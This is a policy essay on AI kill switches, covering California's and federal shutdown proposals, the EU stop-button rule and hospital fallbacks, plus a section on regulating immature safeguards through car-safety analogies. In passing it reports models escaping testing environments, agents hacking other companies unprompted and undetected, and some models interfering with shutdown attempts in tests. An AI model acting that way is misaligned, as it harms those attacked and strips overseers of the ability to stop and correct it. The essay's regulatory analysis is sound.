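People use the term for at least four different actions.

| Action | Who can do it | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent's task | The user, or the organisation running the agent | That task | Programs the agent has already started; the model itself |
| Withdraw a model from users | The developer, and cloud companies that host the model | Answers to customers of those services | Use inside the developer's own company; copies elsewhere |
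| Halt training | The developer | Further changes to the model | Saved versions of the unfinished model; all earlier models |
| Cut power to a data centre | The data centre's operator | Everything in the building, including unrelated services | The same model in other data centres |

Stopping one task disrupts the fewest people, but it can leave work half done. An agent stopped while moving patient records between two databases may leave some in each. Whoever stops it may also have to cancel its passwords, because programs it started on other machines can keep running.

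Withdrawing a model from users doesn't stop the developer from using it internally. That is a serious gap, because in many of the 2026 incidents the models escaped from testing environments. Halting training helps if the danger lies in an unfinished model, but the developer can resume from a saved version. Cutting the power to a data centre may not stop a model either, because data centres have batteries and generators that start when the grid fails, and a large developer usually runs its models in several places.

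None of these actions affects a copy that someone else controls. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. The developer can't switch off a stolen copy. If it has released the weights openly, it can take down the download page, but the copies people already have will still work. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the "power to stop" and safeguards for "irreversible release" as separate gaps in the law. It makes sense to separate them because the last good chance to stop an open model is before its release.

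### California's proposals

California nearly required a kill switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, as well as the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled, so nobody would have had to recall open weights. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' models.

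The bill would have left the decision to use the switch mainly to developers, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Developers would have had to describe in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The drafters had therefore recognized that the safeguard could do harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it might create a false sense of security about smaller models.

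Two years later, Newsom revived parts of it, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave officials until 16 November to advise on several possible changes to the law. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable ones, and an independent organisation would continually check that it worked. The order did not define "kill switch" or require anyone to build one.

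Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down.

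The governor's list of proposals gives emergency shutdown power to "the state" without naming an official. Its only stated ground for a shutdown is "an emergency", and it includes no procedure for court review. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, praised the full report for its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The recommendations are not binding, so a statute would have to establish who signs a shutdown order, what evidence that person needs and how soon a judge can review the order. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly.

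A less prominent recommendation, to speed up incident reporting, may matter just as much. Officials can't stop a model if they don't know it is misbehaving, and Newsom's order refers to agents that hacked other companies "undetected for months" in some instances. Companies now have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The panel would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours, which is still a long time given that software can copy files in minutes.

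### Federal bills

Congress was considering several shutdown powers at the same time, and none had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Power | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Certain emergencies, for systems that could cause "catastrophic harm" |
| Senate draft | September | Federal government could block a model | The model is unsafe |
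| SAFE AI Act outline | 19 November | Federal government could stop a model | "Serious and immediate danger" |

The AI Kill Switch Act was proposed after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill's sponsors cited the attack. One of them, Ted Lieu, said the bill was needed to prevent catastrophic harm, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under the bill, developers might have to throttle or suspend a system rather than shut it down completely. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, describes two more House bills from September, one of which would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write standards for controlling agents.

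The proposals differ on what would happen to California's plan. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), whereas the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections. Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers its own draft, which would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons (*Anthropic's AI Bill*, Tech Times UK, 2026). This limit would make the power harder to abuse, but it would also suit a company that doesn't want officials interrupting its business.

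### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power network. Providers must design each system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and the system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". The EU postponed the start of this requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

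A hospital could use a stop button under Article 14 of the EU AI Act to shut down its own diagnostic tool, but not the general-purpose model underneath it, which other organisations also use. Under separate rules for those models, the European Commission can tell a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The EU's Court of Justice can review these fines.

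Article 14 is the only one of these rules that mentions a safe state, and it doesn't define the term. It probably shouldn't, because it is a performance standard and a safe state for a lift is different from one for a recruitment program. But a provider could comply with the wording by adding a button that stops the software cleanly, even if that leaves the people who relied on it with no substitute.

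### The case for a switch, and the objections

Supporters argue that the danger is no longer hypothetical and that nobody outside the companies can make them act. Becerra said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Rob Reich, a Stanford professor on Newsom's panel, complained that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models. Waiting for an ideal design would also leave the public exposed, because a dangerous model might appear before lawmakers agree on one.

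These are good arguments for making sure that every developer can stop its models and has practised doing so. They are weaker arguments for giving an official the power to order a shutdown. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without a kill-switch law, so it already has some power to intervene. A statute could still improve on improvised action by setting limits in advance.

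The legal commentators Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left three matters "dangerously unclear": who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Their objection fits the proposals well. "Emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are both judgements, as Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out, and neither term specifies what evidence is enough. Some vagueness is unavoidable in an emergency law because nobody can list every way a new technology might go wrong. Lawmakers have less excuse for being vague about what the order would shut off, since the four possible actions are already known.

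### A hospital loses its model

A hospital might use one company's model to write up doctors' notes, decide which brain scans a radiologist should read first, check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations and watch intensive care patients for early signs of trouble. If the government ordered the company to withdraw the model at three in the morning, every request from the hospital would return an error.

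Doctors can type the notes themselves, but the scans are more worrying because, without the ranking, the software shows them in order of arrival. A stroke patient whose scan would have come first is now ninth, and if each scan takes ten minutes to read, that patient waits 80 minutes longer. A simple fallback rule that puts emergency scans ahead of routine ones would recover much of the lost time without AI.

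Hospital staff may not notice when a model that checks prescriptions is shut down. If the hospital's software shows a warning only when the model sends one, an unchecked prescription looks the same as a safe one. The safe state is to mark every new prescription as unchecked and hold the riskiest for a pharmacist to review. In intensive care, the ordinary bedside alarms have to work without the model, and nurses need to know at once that it has stopped monitoring patients.

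So this hospital needs a different safe state for each job, and only the hospital can prepare them. SB 1047 would have required the developer to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but a company selling access to a general-purpose model often doesn't know what its customers do with the answers. Bureau of AI advises organisations to record how each important system can be stopped, who can stop it, how long that takes and what breaks as a result, and then to rehearse stopping it. A rehearsal would show whether the hospital still has a pharmacist on the night shift or has cut that job because the model was reliable.

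Other organisations are less able to rely on a simple fallback. A water company can leave its pumps at their last setting for a few minutes after its model stops, but if they stay there until morning, a tank could be empty or overflowing.

Neighbouring hospitals may have lost the same model, in which case the hospital can't send them stroke patients or borrow their pharmacists. The danger is the same as with Germany's solar inverters, which were harmless when they shut off one at a time. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. Nobody had ordered that stoppage, and many of the computers were working again within days, whereas an emergency order might last much longer.

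A narrower order could avoid much of the damage. If the danger is that agents are breaking into computer networks, the developer might cut off their internet access but let the system keep answering the hospital's questions. This would not help if the answers had become unreliable. An exemption for hospitals would also give attackers a reason to steal a hospital's account.

### False triggers and reluctance

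An official who is unsure whether a model is dangerous has to compare the harm of stopping it with the harm of leaving it on. In simplified form, stopping saves more lives than it costs if

p > C ÷ (s × H)

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the number of people it would kill, s is the share of those deaths a shutdown would prevent, and C is the number of people the shutdown itself would kill. The table applies this to an invented danger that would kill 1,000 people.

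| Situation | Deaths from the shutdown | Share of danger prevented | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals have no fallback | 5 | 80% | 0.6% |
| Hospitals have a good fallback | 0.5 | 80% | 0.06% |
| No fallback, and others have copied the weights | 5 | 10% | 5% |

In the first row, an official should order a shutdown even if the chance of a real danger is only about one in 160. But 159 of 160 such shutdowns would kill five people when there was no real danger. Few officials would keep their jobs after a second such mistake, so they are likely to wait for much stronger evidence than the calculation requires, and by then someone may have copied the weights.

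Companies have their own reasons to hesitate. A developer that withdraws its best model loses income immediately and may permanently lose customers to competitors that stay open. California's plan lets the state step in when a company is reluctant, but it doesn't address the state's own reluctance. Good fallbacks make both more willing to use the switch because they reduce the harm from a false alarm.

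### When the wrong person has control

A safety device can also put too much power in one person's hands. After hijackers seized four American airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that an intruder couldn't break down. The crew still needed a way in if the pilots collapsed. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code, and the door would open after a short delay unless someone inside set a switch to "lock". This also disabled the keypad for several minutes, in case a hijacker had forced a flight attendant to reveal the code.

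On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, who had hidden a serious mental illness from the airline, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain pounded on the door but couldn't get in. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Sixteen months earlier, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had crashed his plane in much the same way, killing 33 people.

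The door worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit. A code that always opened the door would have let in the captain, but also any hijacker who had obtained the code. European regulators instead recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already did. In 2016, the regulators let airlines decide whether to do this. The crash doesn't prove that stronger doors were a mistake, because nobody can count the hijackings they have prevented.

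An employee with sole control of an AI kill switch might use it in anger and cut off thousands of organisations, or might refuse to stop a dangerous model. Requiring two people from different organisations to approve a long shutdown would guard against misuse, and letting either of them order a short pause would help if the other refused to act. But even a short pause could harm a hospital that relies on the model, and the second person may be asleep when a long shutdown needs approval.

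Governments can also misuse a shutdown switch. According to Alston Privacy, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after the company reportedly refused to accept changes to the safety settings of models it supplied under a contract. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law. A designation isn't a shutdown order, and the government says it had real security concerns. Still, the dispute shows how easily a disagreement over contract terms can become a claim about security. The courts also took months to rule, and a company whose main product was shut down for that long might go out of business before it could win its case.

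### Attacks on the switch, and how to test it

A mechanism that can stop a widely used model everywhere is an obvious target. A criminal could steal the credentials and demand a ransom, and a hostile government could switch off a country's AI services just before another attack. A convincing fake order might be enough to trigger a shutdown, since a real one would also arrive suddenly and require immediate action. Companies can reduce this risk by confirming each order over a separate channel, though this adds some delay. The AI system itself may also be a threat, since some models have, in tests, interfered with attempts to shut them down.

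Newsom's order raised the possibility that independent organisations could verify the switch, which is more than the early airbag rules did for cars already on the road. But the verifiers would need to be independent in practice. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told California's senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

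The test should also include the people who depend on the model. A developer could easily show an auditor that it can stop an idle copy in a laboratory, but the auditor would learn nothing from this about the hospital's unchecked prescriptions. The auditor would learn more from a planned interruption of a few minutes, announced to customers in advance. The interruption would carry some risk, but staff would be ready for it, and hospitals would find out which of their systems had no safe state.

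## How to write rules for safeguards that are still immature

A regulator that waits for a safeguard to mature leaves people without protection in the meantime. The history of the American airbag rule gives a rough idea of how many people can die during such a delay.

### What the airbag delay cost

In 1977 the government ordered automatic restraints, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year and reaching all cars by the 1984 model year. NHTSA rescinded the order in 1981, and the replacement did not cover every new car until the 1990 model year. Allowing for the gradual start of both rules, the delay affected about six model years. An estimate of its cost needs four assumptions:

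- About 20,000 people a year died in the front seats of cars in the 1980s.
- Over its whole life, one model year's cars account for about as many deaths as the entire fleet does in one year. This holds if the fleet stays roughly the same size.
- Airbags cut the risk of death by 11 percent, which is NHTSA's figure for drivers.
- Carmakers would have met the 1977 order with airbags.

Multiplying the people at risk by the effectiveness of the device, as in the formula that Aiken and Brumbaugh describe, gives

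lives lost to the delay = 6 × 20,000 × 0.11 = 13,200

Those airbags would also have killed children. Six model years of 10 million cars, each driven for 12 years, make 720 million vehicle-years. At the rate Kahane found for 1990–1997, airbags would have killed about 640 children. The 11 percent already includes the effect of adult deaths caused by airbags, because it comes from comparing death rates with and without airbags. The delay would therefore mean a net loss of about 12,500 lives, spread over the years in which people drove those cars.

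The weakest assumption is about how carmakers would have complied, because they mostly planned to install detachable automatic belts instead of airbags. If only a quarter of the cars had had airbags and the belts had saved no one, the delay led to about 3,100 deaths. That is still ten times the number of people airbags had killed by the start of 2009.

Carmakers and regulators also made poor use of the extra years. The airbags that reached most American cars in the 1990s still killed children, even though Minicars had tested a possible remedy in 1981. Waiting makes a device safer only if someone uses the time to test and improve it.

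### Rules that force technology forward

A company has little reason to pay for a safety device that buyers don't ask for and competitors don't have, but a legal deadline gives every company the same reason to develop it. American law allows such deadlines. A vehicle safety standard must be "practicable", but NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) explains that the technology needn't be ready when the agency issues the standard.

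Courts have set some limits. One warned against standards with many known technical problems and no consensus on how to solve them. Another said it would be hard to call a device practicable if it annoyed drivers so much that they disabled it. Federal law bars dealers and repair shops, but not owners, from disabling required safety equipment.

The federal standard for automatic emergency braking is a current example of a rule that forces carmakers to improve a technology. Almost every new American car already brakes when the driver fails to react, but the standard will require much better systems, which must work at up to 90 mph and avoid pedestrians as well as cars. When NHTSA tested 2025 models, they struggled at high speed and in poor light. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s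 Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency also asked for data on cars that brake when there is no danger.

This is how the court in *PACCAR* wanted regulators to treat an immature device. But some people will die because of the extra two years, and a regulator that always postpones the deadline will no longer force anyone to act.

### Testing for both kinds of harm

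A two-sided test sets one limit for failures to protect people and another for harm the safeguard causes. China's test of chatbot refusals and the American test for child-resistant packaging both work this way. In the American test, at least 85 percent of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80 percent must fail over the whole test. The package must also be fairly easy for adults to open, as CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* explains.

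For years the adults in this test were aged 18 to 45, so it could miss the difficulties of older people with weaker hands. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced them with 100 older adults, aged 50 to 70 according to The Rose Sheet's *In Brief*. A test that measures both kinds of harm can still miss one if it leaves out the people most at risk.

CPSC (1995) estimated that child-resistant packaging had saved as many as 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription drugs. That is good evidence for the packaging, but it predates the change in the adult panel. With the revised test, the agency expected companies to pass the cost of new packaging on to customers, and it exempted products that had to come in metal or aerosol containers.

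Testing more groups of people requires many more trials. Statisticians use a simple rule: if a safeguard makes no mistakes in n trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about

3 ÷ n

It therefore takes about 300 trials without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. Checking ten groups separately takes ten times as many trials. An AI company can run 30,000 prompts fairly cheaply, whereas a carmaker wrecks a car in every crash test.

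The Mercatus Center's *Advanced Air Bags* (1998) objected that even sophisticated airbag tests would impose one solution on people with different needs. That criticism was fair, but airbag deaths fell sharply after NHTSA changed its tests, and a car has to protect whoever sits in it.

### Pilots and phase-in

A pilot puts a device into ordinary use on a small scale before the law requires it everywhere. This is a good way to find common faults. NHTSA's two-year trial of 200 truck tractors, for example, was enough to show that antilock brakes no longer failed as they had in the 1970s.

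A pilot can be falsely reassuring when the harm is rare. Even at the 1990s death rate, the airbag trial planned in 1977 had roughly a one-in-four chance of recording no child deaths in three years. By the rule above, that result would have ruled out only rates above two per million vehicle-years, which is more than twice the real rate.

A phase-in requires the device in a growing share of new products. It protects more people while evidence accumulates, and it limits the number of faulty units if something goes wrong. It can also give smaller firms more time, as the emergency braking rule does with an extra year. But a phase-in makes the mandate harder to stop, because by the time the evidence is clear, suppliers have built factories, as they had for truck brakes in 1974. The law should therefore specify in advance what result would pause the next step.

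### Other ways to comply

A rule can let a company use a different method if the company proves that it works just as well. This matters most when the rule assumes something about the product that later stops being true. American cars must have brake pedals, for example, which makes little sense in a car that no human drives. In 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping that requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*).

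Until such a rule changes, a company can ask for a temporary exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received one in the summer of 2026. Exemptions take time and staff, and some firms may not wait for them. *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab without going through the exemption process.

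A voluntary code offers companies a ready-made way to comply. In the strongest version, a company that follows the code is legally presumed to comply, so a regulator who disagrees must prove that the company broke the law. The EU's code on marking AI content gives signatories a weaker advantage, but 95 companies had signed its section for providers. A presumption saves small firms from inventing their own method. It also encourages all firms to use the same method, with the same faults, so the presumption should lapse as soon as the regulator finds a serious flaw.

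Laws that refer to an outside standard can also get stuck with an old edition. A bill before Congress, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), has a sensible way to avoid this. It would adopt an engineering society's definitions of automated driving and give the Secretary of Transportation 120 days after each revision to decide whether to adopt the new wording. A House committee approved the bill 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*.

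### Monitoring, new tests and recalls

Monitoring a safeguard in use requires knowing both how often it causes harm and how often people use it. Incident reports supply only the first number. Fifty complaints about a filter are far more worrying if it has handled 10,000 messages than if it has handled ten billion. Investigators of airbag deaths had both numbers because the government records every fatal crash and every state registers its cars. Monitoring people's conversations with an AI system is more intrusive, so a regulator may have to accept small random samples.

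Monitoring achieves little unless the regulator can act on the results. NHTSA adopted the sled test seven months after carmakers asked for it, but California kept its furniture test for 38 years. Legislators can help prevent such delays by writing the goal into the statute and leaving the test to the agency, which can amend it without a new vote. But a fast change may contain more mistakes because outsiders have less time to find them, so an emergency test should expire early.

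Changing the test does not fix products already in use. Regulators rely on recalls for those, and the evidence that recalls work is mixed. Mashaw and Harfst, two scholars of vehicle regulation, write that recalls have "no demonstrable systemic effect" on motor vehicle safety, by which they mean the national total. A recall that prevented 50 deaths from exploding inflators would be worthwhile even though its effect would be too small to detect among tens of thousands of road deaths. Their finding is better read as a warning against relying on recalls in place of good standards.

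Remote updates avoid the main weakness of recalls, since nobody has to visit a dealer. But a remote update can also spread a new fault to every user within hours, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Companies should send an urgent correction to a small share of users first, unless the existing fault is more dangerous than a possible mistake in the correction.

### Planned adaptation

Review dates give regulators a reason to look for problems before a scandal forces them to. The policy researchers Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen call it "planned adaptation" when lawmakers commit in advance to revising a rule and someone gathers the knowledge the revision will need. When they surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation in 2010, they found few examples. One of the best known is the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main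 air-quality standards every five years.

Collecting data matters more than setting a review date. Without data, officials reach the review knowing no more than they did at the start, and the easiest decision is to renew the rule. Graham, who oversaw federal regulation at the White House from 2001 to 2006, has called for the government to check whether its rules had the benefits and costs it forecast. This check is far cheaper if the rule requires companies to keep the necessary records from its first day.

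An expiry date is stricter, because the rule lapses unless someone renews it. This puts pressure on regulators but could also remove a useful protection during a political deadlock. Regulators can also postpone the date, as NHTSA did when it moved the sled test's expiry from 2001 to 2006. It is safer to let the test expire while the duty to protect people continues.

### Section 24220 and impaired drivers

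Congress has been trying some of these ideas on a device that hardly exists. Under Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law, NHTSA must require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The system may measure the driver's blood alcohol, monitor their driving, or both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything.

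In 2021, Congress directed NHTSA to require technology in new cars that passively detects impaired drivers. The word "passively" rules out the most mature technology, the ignition interlock, which requires drivers to blow into a tube. Courts already order many convicted drunk drivers to use interlocks, and NHTSA considers them effective. But requiring every driver to use one before every trip might provoke the same anger as the seat-belt interlock of 1974. Congress avoided that problem by requiring technology that nobody sells yet.

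The law allows for delay. It required NHTSA to issue a rule by 15 November 2024, but only if the rule would be practicable, objective and good for safety. If a rule can't meet those conditions, the Secretary of Transportation can extend the deadline by up to three years. NHTSA must also tell Congress every year why there is no rule. If there is still no rule ten years after the law passed, NHTSA must identify the obstacles and recommend how to remove them.

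By late 2026, NHTSA had not issued a rule. In February, its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) reported that no car in production could passively measure whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. Several states were trying out breath sensors in their own vehicles, but drivers had to blow toward the sensors. The agency was still developing its test, including a device that imitates a drunk person's breath, and gave no date for a rule.

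Its main worry was false positives. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, so if a system were wrong 0.1 percent of the time, and every car had it, there would be

227 billion × 0.001 = 227 million errors a year

NHTSA's own figure is "millions to tens of millions", which would fit a fleet with the system in only the newest cars. Most of the errors would affect sober people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. A system in every car that caught nearly all of these would raise about 127 million true alarms and 227 million false ones. It would mistakenly stop someone who makes 1,000 trips a year about once a year.

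The case against waiting is also strong. Crashes involving a driver over the legal limit killed 12,429 people in 2023. *10 Things to Know About the Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Provision*, from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, says that each month's delay means more than 1,000 preventable deaths, which assumes the technology would prevent every death in these crashes. NHTSA attributes 94 percent of such crashes to alcohol, so a system that worked half the time would save about 5,800 people a year once every car had it.

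At that rate there would be about 39,000 false alarms for each life saved. So the system would do more good than harm unless more than one false alarm in 39,000 killed someone. A car that won't start in a driveway seldom kills anyone, though one that stops in a traffic lane might. The greater danger is that annoyed owners would disable the system. Letting drivers clear a false alarm by blowing into a tube might solve this, though NHTSA would have to decide whether the system still counted as passive.

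Politicians have tried to end the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding it (Hoodline, *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan*, 2026). In June, CBT News reported that a repeal bill was still in committee. In October, *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, noted that there was still no rule.

Section 24220 has so far avoided the mistake made with the 1975 truck brakes, since nobody has to install an unreliable device. Its weakness is that nothing happens if NHTSA keeps reporting that the technology isn't ready. Private incentives may do more in the short term. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to include features to prevent impaired driving in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA may add them to its own consumer information.

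### How AI differs from cars

The most helpful difference is that companies can fix AI safeguards faster than safety devices in cars. Anthropic, for example, quickly replaced Claude Fable 5's biology filter. A regulator can therefore require an AI safeguard earlier than a similar car device, provided the company can correct it.

That condition fails once a company releases a model's weights. A carmaker can write to the owner of an old car, but a developer often doesn't know who has copied a model, and anyone with a copy can remove its filter or watermark. Most of the checking for open models therefore has to happen before release.

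AI systems also change much faster than cars. A certificate issued for Fable 5 in June 2026 would have covered a different biology filter from the one in use that August. A new model may also respond differently to the same safeguard. Testing each version from scratch would delay useful corrections, so it makes more sense to run a short automated test after every change and a full one after a major change.

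Finally, researchers have agreed on few measures. Everyone counts road deaths in much the same way, but researchers don't agree on what a refusal is. *HealMed* counted only explicit refusals, whereas Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers. Vehicle law requires a test objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether its car will pass. Few AI tests meet that standard, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An early AI rule may have to set limits on average results and tighten them as the measures improve.

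### A model clause

The following clause combines most of these tools. The periods in it are starting points, since no evidence yet shows which would work best.

1. A provider must achieve [the required result]. It may use any method that passes the current test.
2. The regulator must publish a test with two limits: one for how often the safeguard fails to act when it should, and one for how often it acts when it should not. Both limits apply separately to the groups most at risk from a mistake.
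3. The provider must measure both kinds of error in ordinary use and publish the results every six months. It must report serious harm caused by the safeguard within 72 hours.
4. The regulator may change the test with 60 days' notice. If the safeguard is causing serious harm, the regulator may suspend the test immediately for up to 180 days.
5. The provider must be able to correct the safeguard in every copy of the system it controls. Before releasing a copy it cannot correct, it must show that the system is acceptably safe without the safeguard.
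6. The test expires after three years unless the regulator evaluates and renews it. The duty in paragraph 1 continues, and providers must then prove compliance with their own published evidence.

Content filters fit this clause best. The required result might be a chatbot that does not help users make a biological weapon, and the test would include both dangerous requests and ordinary questions from doctors and biologists. The provider can count refusals and have reviewers check a random sample for mistakes. The clause doesn't settle who chooses the test questions. A government could still use the list of questions to censor its critics, so the regulator should publish the categories even if it has to keep some questions secret.

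The clause works less well for watermarks. Paragraph 2 would limit how often a detector flagged human writing, with separate results for short texts and for people writing in a second language. But it wouldn't cover the case of the researcher whose translated paper really does carry Claude's mark, unless the regulator counted that as a mistake. The monitoring in paragraph 3 is also difficult, because a student falsely accused of cheating would complain to the university, not to the AI company, so universities that use detectors would have to report disputed cases too. Paragraph 5 would require the developer of an open image generator to argue that its unmarked pictures are tolerable, which might be easy for cartoons and hard for realistic faces.

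For a kill switch the clause is inadequate. A switch may not operate for years, so nobody can measure its error rate in ordinary use, and the worst mistake is likely to be an official's decision to use it. The harm also depends on whether a hospital has a substitute ready, and the developer can't arrange that. A different kind of rule suits this problem better. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, examine laws on food, industrial safety and the environment that require companies to plan how they will reach a public goal. This approach works best when companies differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure results, which is true of organisations that depend on AI. A kill-switch law therefore needs another paragraph:

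7. An organisation must keep a fallback for any service that could endanger life if the AI system stopped. It must rehearse the change to that fallback at least once a year.

It would also need separate rules on who can order a shutdown and how quickly a court can review the order.

### Empty rules and large firms

Flexible rules can end up requiring very little. Coglianese argues that performance-based rules work badly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance, and all three are hard with AI. Flexibility also doesn't guarantee cooperation. He points out in The Regulatory Review that businesses and environmental groups have often sued over pollution limits, even though companies could choose how to meet them. Under the model clause, a provider could try to define its errors so narrowly that almost nothing counted as one. The regulator should therefore write the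 definitions and run some of the tests itself.

Deadlines need consequences as well. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of deadlines for setting standards on treating hazardous waste. If the agency missed them, a ban on burying the untreated waste took effect automatically. Lawyers call this a "hammer". For an immature safeguard, a hammer that forced the device into use would be reckless, but a milder one could help. If NHTSA missed another deadline under section 24220, for example, the law could require it to publish error rates for every system that carmakers had developed.

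Compliance costs can give large firms an advantage. If testing and monitoring cost $500,000 a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with $5 million would spend 10 percent. Large firms also have more staff to sit on the committees that write codes, and they may prefer methods they already own. The Mercatus Center advises agencies to consider measurement costs and the effect on small businesses before adopting a performance standard, and to consider large penalties where cheating is likely.

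Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because a small company can release a dangerous model or run a chatbot for suicidal teenagers. The regulator could instead provide the test software free, accept results from a model's original developer when a smaller firm uses it unchanged, and ask for less monitoring from services with few users. The limits on errors would stay the same for everyone.
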